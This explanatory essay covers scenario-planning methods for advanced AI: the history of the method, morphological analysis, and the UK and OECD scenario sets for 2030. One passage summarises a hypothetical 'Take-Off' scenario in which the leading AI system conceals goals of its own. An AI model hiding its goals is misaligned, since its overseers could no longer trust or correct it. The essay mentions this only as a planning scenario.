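# Scenario methods for forecasting advanced AI: consistency, stakeholder engagement and the communication of uncertainty

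## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold, without the claim that it will. Planners usually write several at once, all starting from the same present, and ask how a decision would turn out in each. The practice grew out of American military planning in the 1950s and spread to oil companies, ministries and research institutes. Several exercises now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence, including the UK government's AI 2030 scenarios.

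A labour ministry might have to set its retraining budget now, although most of the people it trains will look for work around 2030. If it asks an adviser how much of today's office work AI systems will do by then, the adviser could answer in several forms, which people often confuse.

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, that can later be checked against events. "There is a 30 per cent chance that bookkeeping jobs will have halved by the end of 2030" is a forecast. One outcome is a weak test of it, but if a forecaster makes a hundred claims and gives each a 30 per cent chance, about thirty should come true. A forecaster whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen is called calibrated.

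A *projection* works out what would follow if a trend continued or a set of assumptions held. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task an AI agent can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, counted in the working time a human professional would need. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, with signs of faster growth in the later data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, extends both trends. Agents could complete week-long tasks by the late 2020s on the slower trend, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 on the faster one. Over three years, a seven-month doubling multiplies the length by about 35, and a four-month doubling multiplies it by 512. A projection does not settle which trend will hold, and it becomes a forecast only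 when someone vouches for its assumptions.

A *scenario* for the same ministry might be that by 2030 AI agents handle most routine office work in private firms, liability law keeps them out of hospitals and public administration, and unemployment rises mainly among recent graduates. Nobody claims that this will happen, so it can't be scored for accuracy. The ministry instead checks whether its parts are compatible (internal consistency), whether it could happen given what people know now (plausibility), and whether the retraining budget would be a mistake if the scenario happened.

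The case for scenarios is strongest under *deep uncertainty*, when people cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model of how things work, or on the list of possible outcomes. The ministry's economists may reason from electricity, where productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after adoption. Its technology advisers may reply that capable AI systems will help remove the obstacles to their own adoption. The two groups are using different models, so averaging their estimates would produce a number that neither group believes.

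The literature is less consistent than these definitions suggest. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) calls the scenario by far the most widely shared tool of futures studies, but also reports that scholars in the field admit to confusion about what the word means. Writers differ on whether it refers to an end state ("the world of 2030") or the path that leads there, and on whether it includes forecasts.

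### Three questions about the future

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) deals with the confusion by sorting studies according to what the user wants to know. Predictive studies address what will happen, explorative studies address what can happen, and normative studies address how someone can reach a given target. Each type has two sub-types, which the online overview *scenario methods* lists by name. In the ministry's case, they would look roughly as follows.

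| Type | Sub-type | What the ministry would write |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | The likeliest number of office jobs in 2030 |
| Predictive | What-if | The same number, if the largest banks automate their call centres next year |
| Explorative | External | Several courses that AI could take, whatever the ministry does |
| Explorative | Strategic | What follows in those worlds if the ministry doubles its retraining budget |
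| Normative | Preserving | How to hold youth unemployment at today's level with the present system |
| Normative | Transforming | A 2030 with a different system of work and income, and the steps back from it to today |

The last row involves backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working back to the steps that would lead there. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, link each of the three questions to a different mode of thinking. The distinction matters because people slip from one mode into another without noticing. An official who reads an explorative scenario as a prediction will complain that it is too extreme, while a campaigner who reads it as normative will ask why the ministry wants that outcome.

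Whether forecasts count as scenarios is contested. Börjeson and colleagues include them because many practitioners do, but concede that early scenario writers would have disagreed. Van Notten and colleagues (2003) instead classify exercises by their goal, their process and the complexity of their result, and add that hybrids are common. Börjeson and colleagues' scheme is probably more practical for a ministry, since it is built on the user's question and so requires someone to write that question down. The rest of this discussion uses the narrower definition of a scenario, which excludes forecasts.

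### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, began writing scenarios for the American military in the 1950s. He thought that war planning relied on wishful thinking, and illustrated this with stories of how a nuclear war might start by accident. In the same decade, RAND staff developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers between rounds and may revise their own. Kahn left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, where he turned to social and political questions. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which brought the word "scenario" into the planning literature.

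Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, learned the technique from Kahn's work. Managers learned little from his first attempt. The scenarios he and his colleagues presented to Shell's senior management in 1972 were more useful because they included a coming scarcity of oil and a sharp rise in its price, which came in 1973. Shell went on to use scenarios throughout the company, and admirers credit them with its rise among the major oil companies. Most of this account comes from people close to Shell, and one company's success over a decade is weak evidence that the method works.

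By then several traditions had developed in parallel. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts them into three schools.

The intuitive logics school follows Shell's approach to scenarios. A group discusses the forces at work, agrees on which are both important and uncertain, and reasons its way to a few contrasting stories. The method's rigour comes from the discussion and from whoever leads it. Published versions range from five steps to twelve or more.

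The French school of scenario planning, *la prospective*, began with public policy. The philosopher Gaston Berger founded a centre for *la prospective* in the 1950s, after conventional forecasting had repeatedly failed in France. He wanted descriptions of a desirable future that could guide the state. Michel Godet later developed the approach for companies and public institutions.

The probabilistic school begins with numbers. In trend-impact analysis, the analyst extrapolates a historical series, lists unprecedented events that could change the trend, and asks experts how likely each event is and how large its effect would be. Cross-impact analysis adds the effect of each event on the probability of the others. Suppose the ministry's experts put the chance of largely automated AI research by 2030 at 0.4, and the chance of mass office layoffs at 0.7 if that happens and 0.1 if it does not.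 The overall chance of layoffs then has to be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.34. If the same experts had earlier put that overall chance at 0.6, their estimates are inconsistent and somebody has to ask them why.

Later practitioners have mixed the three freely. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) lists eight categories of technique with 23 variations, so a ministry that decides to use scenarios still has to choose which technique to use.

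### The steps of an exercise

Under the variety there is a common sequence.

1. **Question.** The ministry names the decision (the retraining budget), the horizon (2030) and the people who will use the result.
2. **Critical uncertainties.** These are factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, advises planners to draw a map of the main variables and how they act on one another, and then to scan systematically for trends and driving forces. An ageing workforce matters a great deal to the ministry, but its course is largely known, so it belongs in every scenario as background. The speed of AI progress is a critical uncertainty.
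3. **Combinations.** Each critical uncertainty gets a few states, such as slow, steady or fast progress. Five uncertainties with three states apiece already give 243 combinations. The team throws out those whose parts conflict and picks a handful of contrasting ones, the scenario set.
4. **Storylines.** Writers turn each chosen combination into a narrative in order of time, which has to explain how the world gets from today to 2030.
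5. **Use.** The ministry runs a stress test: it checks how the planned budget would fare in each scenario, and changes the plan if it fails badly in one of them.
6. **Revision.** Staff watch for signposts, which are observable events or measurements that indicate which scenario the world is moving towards, and rewrite the set when it has aged.

Börjeson and colleagues group the techniques for this work into those that generate ideas and data, those that integrate the parts into wholes, and those that check consistency. Organisations tend to skip the sixth step. In their diagram of how scenario projects work, van Notten and colleagues drew the arrow from a project's content back to its goal as a dotted line, because continuing processes are so uncommon. Skipping the step may do little harm when the subject changes slowly, as land use does, but a set of AI scenarios can be out of date before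 it is published.

### Why advanced AI attracts the method

Forecasting AI is difficult partly because forecasters disagree on the target. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, but Sarma and colleagues review eight definitions, from performing "most economically valuable work" to causing a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The choice of definition moves the forecast date by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two questions sound almost alike to an outsider.

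Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to people conflating three stages: a capability first exists in a laboratory, then firms deploy it widely, then the economy or the balance of power measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A ministry of labour cares mostly about the third stage, while a ministry of defence may have to act on the first. Scenarios can separate these stages reasonably well, because a storyline needs to cover what the systems do, who uses them and when. Writers still have to supply that detail, since "AGI arrives in 2029" is as vague in a scenario as in a forecast.

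AI progress may also feed back on itself. In automated AI research, AI systems do much of the work of developing better AI systems. If they do part of it, the next system may arrive sooner and do a larger part, and so on. The strength of this feedback loop is disputed, and Sarma and colleagues set out three positions. In the first, AI speeds up research a little before it speeds it up a lot, and every stage leaves visible traces, so governments have years to react. In the second, the loop compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory and out of public view. In the third, shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight keep the pace down, so a decade or more could separate full automation of research from systems far beyond human ability. Extrapolation is poorly suited to deciding among these positions, because a trend line drawn before the loop starts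 contains no information about the loop. AI companies hold much of the best evidence, such as internal productivity figures.

The third difficulty is calibration. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of resolved predictions, but AGI would be a one-time event, and no forecast of its arrival had resolved when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past failures. Skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to AI either. In one long tournament, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on such questions) and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate. Forecasts can also change quickly. The community estimate for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved from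 about 2070 to about 2033 in roughly six years, so a government budget based on the first date would have had to be redone.

Avin (2024) writes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that public attention drifts to utopia and catastrophe, leaving the many possibilities between them unexplored. He sees no tool that reliably predicts the future of AI, but values the available ones because they widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language.

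Forecasts of advanced AI are weak in particular areas. That is a reason to try other methods alongside them, but it doesn't show that scenarios work.

### From a research agenda to official advice

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the Delphi method to draw up a research agenda in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered an open questionnaire about which questions and methods the field should prioritize. Twelve of them then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

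Two of the questions under the heading "Concrete Scenarios" were rated important but hard. One of them, identifying the most plausible paths to transformative AI, scored 4.2 for importance, against an average of 3.83 for all questions, but only 2.83 for feasibility, against 3.35. Scenario analysis as a method scored above average for feasibility (4.08) and slightly below average for importance (3.59). Only eight or nine people scored each question, so such small differences mean little. The two questions at the top of the table, how to validate forecasts (4.62) and how to use them to inform decision-makers (4.54), are a clearer signal. Scenarios entered the agenda mainly as an answer to the second. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described scenario planning as a common way to communicate forecasts, thought that AI might need more elaborate versions than intuitive logics, and called for studies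 of how different versions affect the people who receive them.

Even specialists did not always keep scenarios and forecasts separate. One of their questions asked for the "most probable" AI development scenarios, which is a request for a forecast.

Six years later Sarma and colleagues distinguished the two more sharply. Their first recommendation, aimed chiefly at American policymakers, is to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". They borrow their reasoning from military planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because the event is plausible, would matter enormously and would demand preparation. They think AGI deserves the same treatment. They also point out that an official can infer little from a 20 per cent chance of some event about whether any action of hers would change it. Forecasts become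 more useful when they are conditional, for example when they estimate how a trajectory would shift under a different investment policy.

The advice still leaves room for forecasts. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as robust signals and specific AGI dates as weak ones. The ministry could therefore build the first two into all its scenarios and vary the arrival date. Sarma and colleagues also sort expert opinion into three camps and suggest testing strategy against all of them. Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of current systems to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s; the storyline AI 2027 is the most detailed public statement of that view. A second camp thinks deep learning needs further breakthroughs first, which puts AGI anywhere from the 2030s to beyond the 2050s. Economic sceptics may accept early dates for the technology but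 still expect the economy to transform only in the 2040s or later. The ministry can test a plan against these views without deciding which is right. It might find, for example, that a large programme to retrain clerks as programmers is sensible on the sceptics' timeline but pointless on the maximalists'.

They propose that if AI systems complete multi-week software projects on their own, or do more than half of AI research, planners should rethink any scenario that assumes slow progress. They admit that on the shortest timelines, the most important decisions may have to be made before this evidence arrives.

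The review is not presented as systematic, and large language models drafted most of its prose, which the researchers then checked and corrected. It argues for scenarios by analogy with defence planning and offers no test of whether officials who use AI scenarios make better decisions. It also leaves open what "plausible" should exclude, and planners still dispute whether they can choose among scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

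### Three demands that pull apart

A ministry that follows this advice has to meet three demands. The scenarios have to be internally consistent, or nobody can learn from them how the world could go. The right people have to take part, both because no single office knows enough about AI, labour markets and law, and because officials seldom act on a document produced by outsiders. Readers also have to understand what kind of document they are reading and how unsure its writers are.

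Meeting one demand can make another harder to meet. According to Avin, an exercise with too narrow a group of participants gives a partial view, while one with too wide a group becomes unmanageable. Wide participation can also make a scenario inconsistent. Suppose the ministry circulates a draft in which firms adopt AI agents quickly and office employment falls sharply by 2029. The employers' federation objects that reorganising a company takes longer, and asks for slow adoption. The unions want to keep the job losses in because their members need to prepare for them. The treasury asks that income tax receipts stay in line with the official projection. Each request is reasonable on its own and comes from people who know their subject. But a draft that grants all three describes mass layoffs by firms that have barely begun to use the technology, with no loss of tax revenue. The ministry may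 lose groups whose cooperation it needs in 2030 if it refuses the changes, but it will lose readers if it accepts them and explains the contradictions in footnotes.

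## Choosing the uncertainties and narrowing the combinations

The labour ministry's draft ran into trouble over just three factors (AI adoption by firms, office jobs and tax receipts), but a real scenario exercise begins with dozens. Planners cut the list by asking how much each factor matters to the decision and how uncertain its course is.

Suppose the ministry asks its workshop to score every factor from 1 to 5 for importance and for uncertainty. The speed of AI progress might score 5 on both, while the ageing of the workforce might score 5 for importance but only 1 for uncertainty. Office rents score 1 for importance and 4 for uncertainty, so the team drops them.

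Averaging participants' uncertainty scores can hide disagreement. If half the participants are sure that courts will hold employers liable for the mistakes of AI agents, and the other half are just as sure that courts won't, all of them may give liability law a low score for uncertainty. The factor would then be treated as part of the background, although the split is good evidence that nobody knows. A factor can also be partly certain. In GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), drawn up by the UK Government Office for Science in 2023, the background to every scenario includes the expectation that the most advanced models will keep improving for the next few years, but how far they will have improved by 2030 is the first critical uncertainty on the list.

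Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI select factors in much the same way. In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024), the research organisation Convergence Analysis calls these factors strategic parameters, meaning features of the world that largely determine how advanced AI turns out, such as when it arrives and how fast it improves afterwards. For *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control* (2023), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey surveyed specialists in the public and private sectors, asking them to rate possible developments by likelihood and impact. The respondents were fairly confident that many AI systems would interact and less sure about a single powerful agent. A survey can reach more people than a workshop and shows how much they disagree, but someone still has to combine the ratings into scenarios.

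### Two axes or all of them

The simplest way to turn factors into scenarios is to keep only two factors. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the usual workshop, in which the group often picks the two factors it considers most uncertain and combines them into four scenario themes. If the ministry chose AI progress and adoption by firms, one scenario would have fast progress and slow adoption, and the other three would cover the remaining combinations. An official can remember four such scenarios in a meeting without notes and see at once how they differ.

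A two-by-two grid leaves out every factor except the two on its axes. If each factor has two states, *n* factors produce 2ⁿ combinations, and each corner of the grid covers a quarter of them. Five factors produce 32 combinations, eight to a corner. In the ministry's world of fast progress and slow adoption, the best models could be open to anyone or belong to two companies, and liability law could be strict or lax. The writer has to settle such points to tell a story, but the workshop participants never treated them as choices. The scenarios also depend heavily on which two factors are ranked highest. Five factors allow ten different grids, and 27 allow 351.

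Morphological analysis keeps all the factors. The team lists every combination and removes those that contain incompatible pairs of states. The list gets long very quickly:

| Two-state factors | Combinations | Pairs of states to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 180 |
| 27 | 134,217,728 | 1,404 |

The last column shows why the method is feasible. People judge only pairs, whose number grows far more slowly than the number of combinations, and a computer can then remove every combination that contains an incompatible pair. With two-state factors, one incompatible pair removes a quarter of all combinations. Finer scales increase the work, since six factors with five states each produce 15,625 combinations and 375 pairs.

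The filter removes only inconsistent combinations. Dozens may remain, many of them near-duplicates, which is more than any minister will read. The team therefore also needs a rule for picking a handful. The usual rule is diversity, meaning that the scenarios should differ from one another in ways that matter.

### The British set of 2023

GO-Science built its scenarios quickly, in time for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It combined workshops with morphological analysis and drew on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. The team grouped 27 sub-uncertainties, ranging from compute constraints to public sentiment, into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It gave each one an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The capability axis, for example, ran from gradual improvement in systems that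 answer prompts under human oversight to an early form of AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals.

Clustering the uncertainties meant the team did not have to consider 134 million combinations, but it also tied separate factors together. One end of the access axis combined large technology companies, high investment per model and a constrained supply of chips and data. The other end combined start-ups and open-source developers, low investment and plentiful supply. The axis therefore could not represent a world with scarce chips and strong open models.

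Five axes with two ends each gave 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against the others and eliminated the combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the result helped the team choose five it considered diverse and interesting enough. GO-Science conceded that two-ended axes were unrealistically binary, and restored the detail when it wrote the storylines.

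In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, powerful open-source models do serious harm through accidents and misuse. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, technology firms sell narrow but capable systems that automate jobs, and the public turns against them. *AI "Wild West"* has many moderately capable systems with many owners, authoritarian states among them. In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slower than expected and investors look elsewhere. The published scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

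| Axis (2023) | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

None of the five scenarios includes new UK government policies. GO-Science left these out so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios. If *AI Disrupts the Workforce* already included a national retraining scheme, the labour ministry could not use it to find out what its own scheme would achieve. Most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action, so the team also excluded largely favourable scenarios, and all five worlds are difficult. GO-Science admits that it is implausible for the British government to do nothing about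 AI until 2030.

### How different are the five?

A vote can pick five scenarios that are each attractive but do not make a diverse set, because diversity depends on how the scenarios differ from one another. Adding up the differences between two scenarios' published scores on the five axes gives a rough check. *Unpredictable Advanced AI* and *AI Disappoints* differ by 4 on capability, 4 on access, 3 on safety, 0 on use and 2 on cooperation, for a total of 13 out of a possible 20.

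The distances between the ten pairs of scenarios range from 5 to 13 points, with an average of 8.8. Two scenarios can be 20 points apart, but the average for five scenarios can't exceed 12. This is because an axis separates them most when three are at one end and two at the other, and then only six of the ten pairs differ by 4 points on that axis. The set therefore has nearly three-quarters of the maximum possible spread, which is respectable given that some of the most widely spread combinations would make no sense.

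Two pairs of scenarios are only 5 points apart. *Unpredictable Advanced AI* and the "Wild West" both involve unsafe models in many hands. *AI Disrupts the Workforce* and the *Knife's Edge* both involve capable, fairly safe systems controlled by a few firms. A policy that works in one scenario will often work in the other scenario of its pair, so the five scenarios probably give a department fewer than five separate tests.

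The axes also contribute very unequally to the differences between scenarios. Access scores are all at the ends of the scale, with two scenarios at 5 and three at 1. Cooperation barely varies, with two scenarios at 1, two at 2 and one at 3, so no scenario shows what AI would be like if the major powers worked together. This weakens the report's case for stronger international collaboration, which GO-Science lists among its low-regret options on the ground that problems are harder to manage when the response is not global. That may well be right, but the scenarios include too little cooperation to show what it would achieve or where it would fail.

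Summing the differences between scenarios is a crude way to compare them. It gives a one-step difference in safety the same weight as a one-step difference in use, and two scenarios with similar scores can still have different causes. It is useful mainly for finding combinations that no scenario covers.

### The revision of June 2026

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), produced with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, replaced the earlier set two and a half years later. The earlier set had quickly become outdated, as the length of tasks that AI could complete, measured by METR, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and investment, adoption and geopolitics also changed.

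The team kept most of the critical uncertainties but now has six. It separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely firms use AI is a separate question from what happens to jobs. It also moved constraints such as compute from access to capability. That change let the team include the world that did not fit in 2023. In this new scenario, *Open Frontier*, conflict cuts the supply of chips while cheap open models spread.

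Each axis now has a five-point scale, with ends defined relative to the state of AI in 2026. Even a 1 on capability means systems substantially more capable than those available when the report came out. The office says it used the same method as before, but it reports a count of combinations and a vote only for 2023.

All five storylines are new, and they follow three capability trajectories. Progress slows in two of them. *Slow Burn* has limited adoption, little economic gain and few job losses, while *Open Frontier* has more growth, more layoffs and much more crime. In the next two, progress continues until AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In *Augmented Growth*, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. In *Transformation Economy*, firms replace workers with AI, and much of the profit goes abroad. In *Take-Off*, automated AI research produces AI that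 outperforms human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the leading system conceals goals of its own.

| Scenario (2026) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
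| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the storyline headings. GO-Science gives some different scores elsewhere. An annex gives *Slow Burn* a 2 for access, and a chart description puts cooperation in *Augmented Growth* at about 4.

On all six axes, the pairs differ by 8 to 17 points out of a possible 24. A fair comparison with 2023 has to exclude labour displacement. On the other five axes, the pairs differ by 7 to 13 points out of 20, with an average of 9.6, so the closest pairs differ more than they did in 2023 and the set as a whole is somewhat more diverse. Using the conflicting scores instead lowers the average a little, but the closest pairs still differ by 7 points.

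Much of the improvement comes from *Augmented Growth*, a new scenario that GO-Science added to balance risks with opportunities. It scores 5 on cooperation, and the ten pairwise differences on that axis add up to 20, up from 10 in 2023. *Augmented Growth* also has the same capability score as *Transformation Economy*, but AI mostly assists workers in the first and mostly replaces them in the second. The labour ministry can compare the two to study what firms and institutions do with AI while the technology stays the same.

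Despite its higher total, the new set omits a combination that the 2023 set covered. *Unpredictable Advanced AI* combined top capability with fully open access and low use. GO-Science has merged it into *Take-Off*, where a partnership between the US government and a few companies controls the best systems and adoption is high. Every scenario in the new set with a capability score above 1 has a 4 or 5 for adoption and no more than a 3 for access. GO-Science generally assumed that people would make more use of more capable systems, but it concedes that law, culture or the habits of organisations could prevent this. A ministry that expects employers to resist using highly capable systems will have to write its own scenario.

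*Augmented Growth* also seems to break the rule against including UK policy. Its good outcome rests partly on safety standards that allies share, including the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. Britain probably could not share such standards without a government decision. An official who tests a proposal for international AI standards against this scenario will find part of the proposal already in place.

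Users can change the choice of uncertainties to suit their own question. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI. It kept the three scenarios with the more capable systems and reinterpreted other uncertainties. Global cooperation, for example, became partly a question of whether Britain builds its AI or buys it. The result is probably more useful to a hospital planner than the general set. However, it can't be used to test whether a health plan would fail if AI turned out to be less capable.

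### Varying the pace of progress

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) mainly vary how fast AI advances. They developed four trajectories by reviewing the literature, interviewing experts and extrapolating trends, but did not assign probabilities to them.

| Trajectory | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do a range of tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results and much human support |
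| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and need guidance and review |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month, within bounds that people set |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and revise their own strategic goals |

A single axis of this kind could easily be vague, since "fast progress" can mean many things. Hobbs and colleagues therefore score each trajectory on the OECD's capability indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking (including a system's awareness of its own reasoning), knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Because these abilities need not advance together, each trajectory also has two variants, with names such as "Forgetful AI", "Socially-Limited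 AI" and "Digital-Only AI", which let users consider systems that are strong in one respect and weak in another. The paper presents twelve of the almost two million profiles that nine indicators with five levels allow.

This would give the ministry a clearer idea of what AI agents might be able to do in 2030. The ministry would learn much less about who owns them, whether firms use them and who loses a job, so it would have to add those uncertainties itself. That is reasonable if it has the staff. A small department would do better to use the British set, which already combines capability with the other uncertainties.

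The two exercises also differ at the slow end of the range. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence up to October 2025 was insufficient to discount any of their four trajectories, including a plateau at roughly the capabilities of that time. Even the slowest trajectory in the British set of June 2026 includes substantial improvement by 2030. A planner whose budget assumes better AI every year should add a plateau to the five British scenarios, although a plateau that began now would start from a higher level because AI has advanced since October 2025.

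### Making diversity the objective

All these teams relied on judgement to pick their final scenarios. In October 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues described Polyscene, a program that instead picks scenarios to maximise their diversity. It uses automated planning, a branch of computer science concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal, but Polyscene has no goal. Any state the world can reach within a fixed number of events counts as a possible future.

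The analyst first writes a model of the subject, which contains the facts that can change, the events that change them, the conditions for each event, and what each actor wants. She then names the drivers (the critical uncertainties whose final values distinguish one scenario from another), the organisation's concerns, and the outcome the organisation expects. The program, Polyscene, discards sequences of events in which an actor behaves without a motive, events are unconnected, or incompatible facts are true at the same time. Of the rest, it keeps only those in which at least one of the organisation's concerns changes and the ending differs from the expected one. It then returns one sequence for each distinct ending. Sequences that end with the same values on all drivers count as one scenario, even if different events lead to them.

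A toy version of the 1973 oil crisis shows how this works. The two drivers are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether there is a war in the Middle East, which gives four possible endings, as in a two-axis grid. Shell expected a united cartel and peace, so that ending is excluded. When limited to three events, the program finds two of the three remaining endings. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the American economy grows. A split cartel combined with a war takes four events, so the program finds it only if the analyst allows that many.

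The larger case studies are about wars and shipping routes. In the first, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States with 65 types of event, and took the state of relations on 1 January 2021 from a database of news reports. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can end at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵ or 32,768 conceivable endings. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight endings. Five pairs were at war in at least one of them. By the start of 2026, three of the five had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not fought, nor had Russia and the United States, nor had any of the ten pairs that the program left at peace.

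Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including all three wars. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because the program's own starting data already showed seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars broke out among these seven. Listing those seven would have caught every war, but also produced two more false alarms. The researchers also worked after the events, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not as a test in its own right.

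The limit on events strongly affects how many endings the program finds. It finds five with a limit of four events, nine with six and eleven with seven. Even with seven, it finds no ending in which all three wars are under way at once, as they were from 22 to 24 June 2025. Abdelwahed and colleagues correctly point out that their search gives no advantage to familiar futures, but it does give one to futures that need few steps.

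In the second case study, the drivers were whether a shipping route was closed, whether ships were diverted and whether a manufacturer had to stop production. The program produced three endings for each of four routes. The Suez set included the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but the program attributed it to a blockage in the canal, when the ships were avoiding attacks. The set missed the stoppages at European factories a month later, because stopping a production line takes more than five events in the model. The Panama Canal set also included a diversion that occurred, but again attributed it to a blockage, when the cause was drought. A manufacturer that had prepared for longer voyages would have benefited in either case, but one that was watching for the predicted cause would have looked for the wrong warning signs.

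The method is unlikely to transfer easily to AI. Political scientists had already compiled a catalogue of event types for wars, but none existed for shipping, so the team assembled 17 types from the literature and set the conditions for each itself. An analyst of AI would have to do the same and decide, for instance, whether automated AI research can speed up progress without more chips. Experts disagree about this, but the program would treat the analyst's answer as a fact.

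Counting distinct endings is also a coarse measure of diversity. The five British scenarios of 2023 have five different sets of scores, so they would get the highest diversity score even though none of them includes cooperation. Polyscene can avoid such gaps by returning every ending it reaches, as long as the model allows for cooperation. It reached only eight endings in the study of wars, but a richer model with a higher limit could produce hundreds, and the analyst would again have to pick a handful.

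## Internal consistency and how it is tested

A team may reject a combination for any of four reasons: it contradicts itself, its parts work against each other, it is implausible, or it does not matter to the decision. Planners often do not distinguish between these reasons. In 2023, for example, GO-Science filtered out implausible and incoherent combinations together. The labour ministry's drafts show why it helps to keep the reasons separate.

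Two statements in a scenario form a *logical contradiction* when their meanings make it impossible for both to be true. For example, if AI agents do all of a country's bookkeeping in 2030, people can't still be doing a fifth of it. The writers have to drop one statement or define its terms differently.

In a *causal tension*, both statements could be true, but one makes the other hard to explain. An example is the draft in which firms made mass layoffs when they had barely begun to use AI. A recession could explain the layoffs, and so could managers expecting AI to replace the dismissed staff soon, but the writers would have to include that cause in the story.

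A scenario is *implausible* when its parts fit together but the evidence makes it hard to believe. Suppose AI agents replace half of all office workers by next spring, unemployment soars and income tax receipts collapse. Each step follows from the one before, but the date is hard to believe because large firms take years to reorganise.

Whether a scenario is *irrelevant* depends on the user. A scenario in which AI transforms drug discovery but doesn't change office work may be consistent and plausible. It would hardly affect a budget for retraining clerks, but a health ministry would want to keep it.

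| Reason for removal | What settles the matter | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | The definitions | Delete the combination, or repair the definitions |
| Causal tension | An argument about causes | Look for a further cause that would relieve it |
| Implausibility | Evidence, which changes | Set it aside and look again at the next revision |
| Irrelevance | The user's decision | Leave it out for this user, keep it for others |

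### Checking pairs

Morphological analysis tests pairs of states for consistency, and teams differ in how finely they grade each pair. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of signs of technology that observers could detect from a distance, scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). Claude, a language model, supplied arguments, but people made the final assessment. Unlike a yes-or-no test, a scale like this can distinguish a contradiction from a tension, but researchers must still choose the score below which they reject a pair.

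Checking elements in pairs misses some conflicts. Suppose a ministry is considering a retraining scheme, a wage subsidy and early retirement, each of which would cost 40 per cent of its budget. Any two are affordable together, so every pair passes, but a scenario with all three would cost 120 per cent of the budget. Teams also need to check some larger groups, although the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size.

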